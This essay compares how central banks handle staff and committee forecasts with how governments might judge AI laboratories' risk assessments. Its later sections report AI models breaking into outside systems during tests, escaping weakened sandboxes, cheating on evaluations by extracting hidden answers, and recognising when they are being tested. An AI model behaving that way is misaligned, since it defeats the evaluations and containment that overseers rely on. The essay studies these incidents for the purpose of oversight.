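To help isolate the effect of publishing transcripts, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared new members with experienced ones, on the theory that new members have more to gain or lose from how they appear. After the FOMC agreed in 1993 to publish its transcripts, new members prepared more thoroughly, covering more topics and citing more data, but engaged less in back-and-forth debate. On balance, they seem to have become more influential. Publication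 may therefore improve the views members bring to a meeting but make members less willing to debate them.

Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* recommends changing the Fed's dot plot to show each participant's projected interest rates next to the same person's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth. Outsiders could then tell whether a participant who wants higher rates expects more inflation or is less willing to tolerate it. The paper also recommends naming the participants, so that the public can see whose forecasts have been accurate.

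Linking the forecasts seems to have little downside, because it reveals the reasoning without identifying anyone. Naming members is riskier. It would reward those who are right when the staff are wrong, but an unsure member might prefer to stay close to the staff forecast to avoid being wrong alone. Publishing the names several years later would reduce this problem but might not remove it, since the members Meade and Stasavage studied became more cautious even though their words would stay secret for five years.

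## Who should own the forecast, the staff or the committee?

Whoever owns a forecast has to answer for it as their own view. At the Federal Reserve, the staff own the main forecast and policymakers submit separate ones. At the Bank of England, the staff do most of the work but the committee owns the result. Members are freer to disagree with a forecast the staff own, because they never have to approve the numbers. When the committee owns the forecast, the public knows who is responsible, but members have to agree on one set of numbers, which can hide their doubts and delay corrections. Reviewers in both 2012 and 2024 encouraged the Bank of England to pay more attention to views that its agreed forecast left out.

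### Three arrangements

| Central bank | Who prepares the main forecast | Who answers for it | How a policymaker can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Board staff | Board staff | Submit a different projection, which the Fed publishes without a name |
| Bank of England | Staff and committee together | The nine-member committee | Argue for changes before publication, or explain the disagreement afterward |
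| Sweden's Riksbank | Staff, for the board | The five-member Executive Board | Formally object to the forecast, by name |

According to Bernanke, most central banks in advanced economies publish one detailed forecast each quarter, which their policymakers formally approve. Approving a single forecast is easier for a small committee whose members work in the same place, since they can go over the numbers with the staff for several weeks. The FOMC tried to produce a collective forecast in 2012 but failed because its participants, who are spread across the country and meet for only two days at a time, couldn't agree on how to approve one.

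The Riksbank has the smallest committee of the three. Its forecast has included a path for its own interest rate since 2007, and board members can object to the forecast as well as to the rate decision. Lars Svensson had proposed in 1999 that committees leave forecasting to their staff, but once he joined the board in 2007 and had a vote, he repeatedly objected to both the forecast and the rate decision. He thought, for example, that the Riksbank's forecasts of foreign interest rates were too high. His objections are recorded under his name, so anyone can check whether he or the majority was right.

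### What Stockton found at the Bank of England

In 2012 the Bank of England's governing body, the Court, chose David Stockton to review the forecasts that the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) publishes. Stockton was the Fed economist whom Greenspan had asked about productivity twenty years earlier. For *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee’s Forecasting Capability* (Stockton, 2012), he spent about nine weeks at the Bank, watched the staff and the MPC prepare a forecast, and interviewed everyone who had served on the committee since 2007.

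The staff began each forecast by updating the MPC's previous one for new data. Members then debated and adjusted it until they reached what the Bank called their "best collective judgment". Stockton was impressed by the debates and found no flaw that needed urgent action.

The MPC's forecasts had become much worse. Before the financial crisis, its forecasts of growth a year ahead had a root mean squared error of 1.31 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 1.38 for the average of about 25 outside forecasters. From the middle of 2007, the MPC's error was 3.54 points and the outsiders' was 3.21. The MPC overestimated growth by an average of 2.27 points over that period, compared with 1.61 for the outsiders. Part of that gap arose because the MPC's headline number was its forecast of the most likely outcome, while its forecast of the average outcome was too high by only 1.91 points.

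Stockton was more concerned that the errors kept going in the same direction, with growth forecasts too high and inflation forecasts too low. The Bank blamed tight credit, weak productivity, expensive oil and a fall in the pound, among other things. He found this broadly persuasive, but it didn't fully explain why the errors persisted. The MPC might have been unlucky or had the wrong view of the economy, or the process might have been too slow to change. It was hard to tell which, because the Bank did little systematic, quantitative analysis of its errors.

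A committee that revises its forecast too slowly can make similar errors several times in a row, even if every revision is an improvement. Suppose the MPC forecasts 2 percent inflation and new evidence points to 4 percent, but each quarter it closes only half of the remaining gap. Its next three forecasts are 3, 3.5 and 3.75 percent, and all of them are too low. Starting every round from the last agreed forecast makes such a run of errors more likely, and Stockton found that the Bank had few ways to prompt a fundamental rethink.

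Committee ownership probably made it harder for the staff to challenge the MPC. They were updating a forecast that belonged to their superiors, and Stockton thought they had too few incentives and opportunities to challenge it on important questions. They were also less experienced than the MPC's members, partly because the Bank moved them between jobs so quickly.

A consensus forecast could also hide disagreement among the members. If five members expect 2 percent inflation and four expect 3 percent, they might compromise on about 2.4 percent, which none of them expects. Readers of the published forecast could not tell that the committee was split.

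### Stockton's options

Stockton offered 21 options for the Bank to consider, without firmly recommending any. Four of them would have changed who owned the forecast or made individual members answer for it:

- The staff would write their own forecast and present it to the MPC before each quarterly report.
- Each member would give a personal forecast of growth and inflation while the MPC was still working on the joint one.
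- The Bank would publish a summary of those personal forecasts.
- Members would vote on the forecast as well as on the interest rate, and the Bank would publish the result.

The first two seem the most useful for independent judgment, because members would see where they differed before they started to compromise. Both would also create a record that the Bank lacked. Because FOMC members and staff had written separate forecasts, Romer and Romer could test whether the members improved on the staff forecast. Nobody can run that test on the MPC with only one joint forecast.

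Stockton acknowledged that a staff forecast would cost money and require a more assertive staff, and that publishing individual forecasts could distract from the MPC's main message. He also doubted that adopting all his options six years earlier would have made the Bank much more likely to foresee how severe the financial crisis would be. The Fed's experience supports him, since its staff wrote their own forecast and in December 2007 still expected no recession.

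### What changed after Bernanke's review

In July 2023, after the surge in inflation, the Court commissioned another review, this time from Ben Bernanke. In its response, the Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of his recommendations, which it grouped under three aims: better data and models, a forecast process that helps the MPC more with its decisions, and clearer communication. It also noted his finding that the MPC's forecasts had been about as accurate as those of other central banks and British private forecasters.

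Stockton had described some of the same problems in 2012. He had warned that COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, contained very little about the financial system. By 2024 the Bank was considering whether to redevelop COMPASS or use a different model. It admitted that in a period of large shocks it had struggled to combine the results of several models with human judgment in one central forecast. Stockton had also criticized the Bank for doing too little to study its forecast errors and use the findings to improve its models, and the Bank now promised a modern system for doing both.

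The review also found that nobody had precisely defined "best collective judgment". In practice, it meant more than majority agreement and often something close to consensus.

The MPC could even approve and formally own a forecast that none of its members believed. The Bank's forecasts usually assume that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect. If markets expect a rate of 5 percent and the MPC expects 4 percent, the forecast will show weaker growth and lower inflation than members think likely. Bernanke later wrote that the Bank's use of market rates had, on several occasions, led to forecasts that misrepresented the committee's views and confused the public.

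His main remedy was to put less weight on the central forecast and use alternative scenarios more. The Bank of England agreed that scenarios could make it easier to reach a joint forecast, because a minority view could have its own scenario. But it also noted that members would have less time to discuss the central forecast, that somebody would have to choose which risks deserved a scenario, and that the MPC would still need to give the public a clear common account of its thinking.

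The Bank also said its old approach had worked well while shocks were small. The MPC could raise rates when its forecast showed inflation above target in the medium term and cut them when it showed inflation below. The committee could then explain its decision by pointing to its forecast, which is an advantage of committee ownership. If the staff published a forecast of 3 percent inflation and the committee left rates alone, members would have to explain why they disagreed with the forecast or why they were willing to accept 3 percent inflation.

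The Bank has since made disagreement easier to see. It began publishing scenarios in 2025, and since November of that year its minutes have included a short statement from each member. But members still have no independent staff forecast to compare with the joint one.

### Bernanke's plan for the Fed

Bernanke proposed the opposite arrangement for the Fed. In May 2025 he suggested a quarterly *Economic Review*, which the Fed would release alongside its interest rate decision. It would contain a forecast "owned" by the Board's staff, explain the assumptions behind it, and sometimes include alternative scenarios.

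Bernanke's model is the European Central Bank (ECB), whose governing body is also large and widely dispersed. The ECB's staff lead the forecast, and policymakers do not formally approve it. Investors still follow it closely because policymakers refer to it, and the ECB has sometimes delayed a decision until the next forecast. This supports his argument that a staff forecast would attract attention, but also suggests that policymakers can depend heavily on a forecast they do not own.

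FOMC participants would have some influence under Bernanke's plan. They could comment on the forecast in briefings before the meeting, though the staff would have the final say, and they could choose which of three or four scenarios to publish. Participants already tell the Fed in writing whether they agree with the staff's forecast, but the Fed keeps their answers secret for five years. Bernanke would publish a summary of those answers each quarter. This may be the most valuable part of the plan, because it would show how far policymakers accept the staff's view while the decision still matters.

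Some of the Fed's staff worry that publishing their forecasts would make them less frank. They might hesitate, for example, to show the Committee the effects of a tax change that Congress had not yet passed. Bernanke suggests that they could put such cases in scenarios that only the Committee sees. This would not help if the sensitive part were the baseline. Staff who expected a recession might soften a forecast that investors were about to read, much as FOMC members grew more guarded once they knew the Fed would publish their transcripts.

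### Who would answer for the errors?

William English, a former director of the Fed's monetary affairs division, responded to the proposal at the conference where Bernanke presented it. In *Discussion of “Improving Fed Communication”* (English, 2025), he called the changes very risky. He argued that the public would get two forecasts, one from the staff and one from the participants, and would focus on the differences between them. When they conflicted, the chair would be tempted to call the new document "only the staff view", which would defeat its purpose.

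English also asked why the Board's staff should write the forecast. The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks would be giving the Board and its chair control over the Fed's most prominent forecast, and it was unclear how anyone could dissent from it. He was also skeptical of the scenarios, because they would show only the staff's guess at how the Committee would respond to events. Publishing a financial crisis scenario at a dangerous moment could even help cause one.

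He would start instead with the projections that participants already submit. The Fed would ask them for more of their assumptions and then publish an explanation of the median forecast, which participants would approve. The trouble is that the median may not be anybody's forecast. Suppose three participants make these projections:

| Participant | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 4.0% |
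| Second | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Third | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The medians are 2.5 percent inflation and a 3.5 percent interest rate, but the participant who expects 2.5 percent inflation wants a rate of 3 percent. The staff would have to justify a combination that no participant chose.

Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, the economists who write Money and Banking, made the accountability objection most directly in June 2026. They argued that if the staff's forecast were wrong year after year, no individual policymaker would be accountable for the error, except perhaps the chair, who oversees the staff, and Congress would not know whom to blame. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would welcome the staff forecast as an addition, but they would keep the participants' projections at the center and identify who made each one.

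Their objection is strong against a plan that would let policymakers hide behind the staff. But it applies to the current system too, because the public cannot tell which participant made which projection. Joint ownership does not solve the problem either, since any of the MPC's nine members can say they went along with the others. Of the three central banks, only the Riksbank has a regular way for individual policymakers to reject the official forecast under their own names.

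The staff could answer for their forecasts by publishing and explaining their past errors, but committee members would still be responsible for relying on those forecasts or ignoring them. The public can hold each side responsible only if it can see what each thought at the time, which is why Bernanke's summary of participants' reactions is so important to his plan.

Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy would have the FOMC write the scenarios itself, using the process that now produces its projections. According to Money and Banking, the Committee would state the conditions under which it would raise or cut rates, without promising to do either. Such scenarios would reveal more than the staff's guesses about the Committee do, but they would be hard to produce. English recalled that the Committee tried something similar in 2012 and found it very difficult to describe its policy decisions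 in alternative scenarios.

These proposals would change what the Fed publishes more than how participants form their views. As long as participants read the staff forecast before submitting their own, their numbers will probably stay close to the staff's, whoever owns the published forecast.

### Warsh's case against forecasts

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, thinks the Fed relies too much on forecasts, whoever writes them. Money and Banking quotes his complaint about "false precision and analytic complacency" in the Fed's near-term forecasting. He also thinks policymakers sometimes treat their forecasts as commitments and so change course too late.

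Warsh has argued for more than a decade that the Fed's forecasts encourage conformity, according to *Kevin Warsh Wanted a ‘Good Family Fight’ at the Fed*, a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. He thinks that once policymakers issue a forecast, they give too much weight to evidence that confirms it and too little to evidence that doesn't.

The record is consistent with this but does not prove it. FOMC participants were slow to raise their inflation projections in 2021, and Stockton had found similar inertia at the Bank of England, but forecasters can also be slow because they misunderstand the economy. The staff's 2021 forecasts should offer a partial test once they are public. The staff had no published forecast to defend, so if they were as slow as the participants, publication is unlikely to be the main cause. The test would be only partial because what policymakers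 were saying may have influenced the staff.

Warsh did not submit an interest rate projection at his first meeting as chair, in June 2026 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the dot plot, which charts these projections, is more trouble than it is worth. But Cecchetti and Schoenholtz argue that the Fed publishes too little about how it makes decisions, and that dropping the projections would make it harder to hold policymakers to account.

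Dropping participants' own projections could also make members more dependent on the staff. If the staff kept writing the Tealbook, the staff forecast might be the only complete forecast at the meeting. Researchers would later have no projections from participants to compare it with.

### The task forces and Waller's objection

On the evening of June 16, after the first day of that meeting, Warsh told his colleagues over dinner that five panels of outside experts would examine how the Fed works. Governor Christopher Waller objected, according to several unnamed people familiar with the dinner cited in the Hindustan Times report. Waller said he could predict the panels' conclusions if Warsh told him who was on them. He did not believe there were brilliant ideas that everyone had missed.

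His objection applies to most outside reviews. Stockton had spent much of his career at the Fed, where the staff own the forecast, and one of his suggestions for the Bank of England was a staff forecast. Bernanke had long experience of the Fed's internal scenarios, and he recommended more scenarios. Their backgrounds don't make either suggestion wrong, but a committee that wants an independent check on its staff gets a less independent one if the chair alone chooses the reviewers.

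The Federal Reserve (2026) says that the task forces will work independently, with support from Fed staff, and report their findings to the FOMC. Warsh says that they will not impose anything and that the FOMC will decide. James Bullard, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, defended the plan, saying that credible outsiders help build support for change. Some skeptics also praised the choice of leaders.

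The panels cover communications, the Fed's asset holdings, data, productivity and jobs, and how the Fed thinks about inflation. Each has three leaders from outside the Fed. For communications, Newsquawk's *Fed announces leadership and objective for monetary policy task forces* (2026) names Peter Fisher, a business school professor; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. King was governor during Stockton's review, so he has first-hand experience of a committee-owned forecast.

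The panel on productivity and jobs offers an early, limited test of Waller's prediction. Saphir and Schneider's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* reports that its leaders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who is working with the AI company Anthropic. At a public forum in San Francisco on November 16, Andreessen said that the size of AI's economic effect would disappoint both utopians and doomers, according to the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*. One remark is weak evidence about what the panel will recommend, but it suggests that members' backgrounds are an imperfect guide to whether they will predict an enormous effect.

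### What the Fed had published by December 2026

The San Francisco forum was the only public event on the task forces' schedule, and none appears to have published a report by early December. In his prepared remarks there, Warsh described scenarios that the Fed's staff had written about AI. In one, AI displaces workers, and in another, disappointing returns on AI stocks drag down the wider market. He stressed that these were illustrations, not predictions, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. So Warsh distrusts forecasts but still finds a use for the staff's scenarios.

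The Fed has also changed its calendar. On November 12, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the FOMC will still meet eight times in 2027 but will vote on interest rates at only seven of those meetings. It will use the late October meeting to discuss broader questions of strategy. Warsh plans two such meetings in 2028.

In 2012 Stockton had suggested that the Bank of England hold four similar meetings a year, on subjects that the regular forecast rounds left too little time to explore. A strategy meeting could help members form their own view of a question such as productivity growth before a vote depends on it. But one meeting a year is not much, and its value will depend partly on whether members or the staff choose the questions.

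The future of the participants' own projections is less certain. Earlier versions of the 2027 calendar marked the March, June and September meetings with asterisks to show that participants would submit projections. The new version omits them, according to the Korean news report *미 연준, 2027년 금리 결정 7번만…10월 회의는 '전략 토론'* (Kim, 2026). That may mean only that the Fed has not decided. Its review of communications, which covers the projections, was due by the end of 2026, according to *Fed unter Warsh* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

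## How far does a government overseeing an AI lab resemble a committee advised by its staff?

Like a rate-setting committee, a government that oversees an AI laboratory knows less than its advisers, and the gap is probably wider than at any central bank. But the government lacks most of the reasons that make it reasonable for the FOMC to follow its staff. The laboratory gains if its overseers think its models are safe, and outcomes rarely show whether its risk ratings were right. The government also has few independent estimates to compare those ratings with, and some mistakes would be permanent.

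### Proposals for a joint laboratory

The closest counterpart to a central bank would be a laboratory, owned jointly by several governments, that builds the most advanced AI models. Its governing body would include political members representing those governments. They would decide whether to train or release a model, largely on the advice of the people who build it.

Chatham House describes the idea of an AI laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as increasingly prominent. In the version from CFG, a European think tank, two independent expert boards would guide the laboratory, one on whether its work fits its mission and one on scaling and deployment. The member countries, at first those of the EU and the European Economic Area plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, would keep ultimate control. This arrangement is close to the Fed's, in which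 experts advise and officials vote.

The *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would be a joint venture of member states and citizens, with an initial endowment of at least $15 billion. Its owners would hold it democratically accountable for safety, though most of them could not measure the risks themselves. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), writing for a Canadian think tank, discuss a joint international lab as a response to the dangers of highly advanced AI.

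No such laboratory seems to exist yet. The European Commission has compared its own initiatives to CERN, but Irgens and Hoos argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that these initiatives fall far short of a shared research center. For now, the nearest case is a government reading a private laboratory's risk assessment of its own model.

### What a laboratory's risk assessment contains

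Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" with each major release, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, judges the model against thresholds that the company set for itself:

| Risk | Anthropic's judgment of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Treats the threshold as reached |
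| Helping to develop new ones (CB-2) | Not reached |
| Speeding up AI research | AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of development |
| Developing new kinds of cyberattack | No indication that it can |
| Catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend | Risk is "low" |

Anthropic gave similar ratings to its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). (Fable is the same model with stricter safeguards.)

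These thresholds require a good deal of judgment. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed its conclusion.

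Outsiders do only part of the testing of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations of the previous Mythos model in-house. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess alignment or check whether the model had crossed any of the company's thresholds. METR drafted the summary in the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's work therefore supports the card's conclusion on AI research but not its misalignment rating.

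The reasoning behind the misalignment rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. It builds the rating from a chain of eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support this:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
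- Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to go wrong make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The way it trained these particular models also makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- Its tests of the finished models make it "unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks would each miss a dangerous model 30 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. But if they always fail together, perhaps because the model can tell when it is being tested, all three miss it 30 percent of the time. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

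If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

### The expertise gap and the laboratory's stake

Many FOMC members are economists, and those who doubt their staff can look at the same public statistics. Politicians overseeing an AI lab could rarely repeat its tests, and much of the evidence, such as records of how employees use unreleased models, stays inside the company.

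This wider gap strengthens the case for deferring to the laboratory, but only on questions the laboratory can answer. Expertise did not help the Fed's staff forecast growth a year ahead in the 1990s, and AI laboratories are running into limits too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction than before. Models now score too close to the maximum on its best tests for the results to reveal much.

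Unlike the Fed's staff, an AI company has a financial stake in the advice it gives, because it earns money from the models it releases. This weakens the case for deferring to it. Economic models of self-interested advice predict that overseers who know about this stake will discount the company's reassurances, and so lose some of the information that only the company has.

A joint laboratory would have no private shareholders, but it could still have a stake in its models being used. CFG justifies its plan partly by Europe's need to compete in a market where no single European government or company can afford the investment. The *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would earn revenue by licensing its technology. Governments that had spent billions on an AI model might also be reluctant to hear that it was unsafe to use. The overseers would then share their advisers' bias, which the models of interested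 advice leave out.

A company's interests don't always favor speed. On November 30, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Anthropic's recently listed shares were up 8 percent after the announcement.

Although a laboratory may benefit from looking careful, a warning of this kind also costs it money, whereas a reassurance is profitable. Overseers therefore have more reason to defer when a laboratory says a model is dangerous than when it says a model is safe. But Anthropic made this decision by itself, and it will also decide in January whether the safeguards are good enough.

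### Few outcomes and few rivals

Within a few years, outcomes show how far off a Fed staff forecast was. An AI lab's most important prediction is that a catastrophe is unlikely, and a few years without one provide very little evidence that the prediction was right.

To see how little, suppose that "low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in the six months that a risk report covers, and that overseers want to rule out a true chance of 1 in 100. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the probability of getting through *n* periods safely would be

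0.99ⁿ,

which does not fall below 5 percent until *n* reaches 299. At two reports a year, that would take about 150 years. Someone would also have to say what number "low" stands for.

Researchers can check narrower predictions sooner. Anthropic had described the rise in its models' general capabilities as a one-time jump. In the card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company says the data now fit a lasting change in the trend better. The earlier description implied slower future progress than the new one does. A single revision isn't enough to establish whether Anthropic tends to underestimate progress.

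The case for deferring to Fed staff rests on decades of forecasts that researchers could check. There are too few outcomes to check an AI lab's judgment in the same way, so the case for deferring to the lab is weaker, even if its judgment is excellent.

Rival assessments are also scarce, and most of them start from the laboratory's own work:

- In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, using an unredacted copy that the company supplied.
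- In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, again with non-public material from the company.
- In October, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods of the August risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

A review like this can expose a bad argument, as the October review did. But reviewers who start from the laboratory's evidence may repeat its mistakes, much as FOMC members who read the staff forecast before making their own tend to err in the same direction as the staff.

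METR has also produced something closer to a rival estimate. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic reported in its card that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's threshold of 2. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, so the two don't directly contradict each other, but Mowshowitz thinks the estimate meant Anthropic could not be confident. He also cites a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95 percent interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 100 reruns of the estimate, 32 results were 2 or higher.

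Governments can do some testing of their own. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release alongside METR and Frontier Design. The institute is a small counterpart to the many private forecasters who have predicted American inflation since the 1960s.

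### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the FOMC sets the wrong interest rate, it can change it at the next meeting, usually about six weeks later. Some of the damage can last for years, as the 1970s showed, but the Fed eventually brought inflation down.

An AI company can also reverse some of its decisions, for example by withdrawing a model from its own servers. It cannot undo the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, or take back instructions the model has given for making a weapon. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in its August report.

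When a mistake could be permanent, small differences in probability matter much more. Suppose a six-week delay does 1 unit of harm and would prevent a disaster that does 10,000. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000. A rating of "low" could cover chances above and below that threshold, so political members could accept the laboratory's rating and still not know how to vote.

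Overseers therefore have less reason to defer to a reassuring assessment when a mistake could not be undone. But knowing that a mistake would be permanent does not help them make a better assessment, and delay can also do serious harm, for instance if a less careful competitor moves ahead.

### How a scoring rule changes the headline

The Fed staff's forecast for early 2021 depended on a convention about whether Congress would pass more stimulus. Measurements of an AI model can depend far more on a convention, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

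METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
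|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

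Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success and 50 percent if the cheating attempts are left out. Depending on the rule for counting cheating, the same ten attempts could therefore put the time horizon below, above or at 20 hours.

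The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the overseers want to know. If they are asking whether the model could replace a programmer, cheating should count as failure, because the work would be useless. If they are worried that it might get around restrictions, its ability to cheat is part of the danger. An overseer who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that someone had chosen how to score cheating.

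METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Without a reliable independent measurement, it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

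Decisions about thresholds can hide similar choices. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Those reasons are sensible, but a reader who saw only a list of crossed thresholds would not learn of the result.

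The threshold for AI research is an even clearer example, because it applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a certain acceleration. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model did not double the pace of research. The next day, according to Mowshowitz, it updated its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, but they would give an overseer very different impressions.

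### What the incidents of July 2026 revealed

In July 2026 it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as very low. The August risk report raised the company's misalignment rating to "low". Anthropic explained in the September card for Mythos 5.1 that the incidents had made it more uncertain.

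The tests had relied on the models being sealed off from the outside world. The earlier rating also seems to have given too little weight to what a model might do if it wasn't sealed off. According to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. The difference matters because a company can fix a misconfigured test without changing its view of the model. Anthropic's first explanation was also the more comfortable one for the company.

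Later tests supported the concern about the models' behavior. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to contain the model. Mythos 5, from June, used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

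The steep fall may not reflect real progress, because Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Central bank staff don't have this problem, because measuring unemployment doesn't change it.

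Another assumption behind Anthropic's protection against biological weapons failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block dangerous help did not run on 133 million conversations with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Outside experts could have tested the filters thoroughly and still missed the gap, because the problem was where the company had switched them on.

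These failures show that the assessments rested on some false assumptions, but not how well calibrated the assessments were. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they consider 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not prove that "very low" was the wrong rating. They are also a biased sample, because assumptions that hold are rarely reported. No published study yet seems to compare laboratories' risk ratings with outcomes, as Romer and Romer did for the Fed staff's forecasts.

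## What would let political members judge a lab's risk assessments for themselves?

Political members could judge a lab's risk assessments better if they had their own experts, evaluators inside the lab, and a record of how its past predictions had turned out. They would also need to separate how large a risk is from how much risk is acceptable, two questions that labs now tend to answer together. By December 2026, several governments had testing bodies, and Anthropic and OpenAI had let in a few outside evaluators on terms the companies largely controlled. The case for scoring predictions and separating the two questions is inferred mostly from central banks. None of these arrangements would let members confirm that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

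### Governments' own experts

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, sometimes tests models before their release, as it did with Mythos 5.2. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, under an earlier name, the center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test new models before and after release. Both bodies have tested models by agreement with the companies, so what they see has depended partly on what the companies are willing to show them.

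The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

The Fed's experience gives some support for a second staff. Ellis and Liu found that the Reserve Bank presidents, who have their own economists, added information to the Board staff's forecasts of growth and unemployment, but did not find this for inflation. At the Bank of England, outside members won a say in what the central staff worked on. By analogy, political members should be able to choose some of the questions their testers investigate and hear the answers from the testers rather than through the laboratory's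 summary. This is an inference, because no political board has yet overseen a leading AI laboratory in this way.

The comparison with central banks fails on access, because a government tester can't study an unreleased model unless the company provides it.

Governments may also end up relying on the same outsiders as the laboratories. METR partners with the UK institute, gives technical help to the EU AI Office and belongs to a consortium that NIST set up. It also reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has agreed to assess OpenAI's models. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. But if its methods miss a risk, a government's testers and the laboratory could easily miss it too, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that a model is safe.

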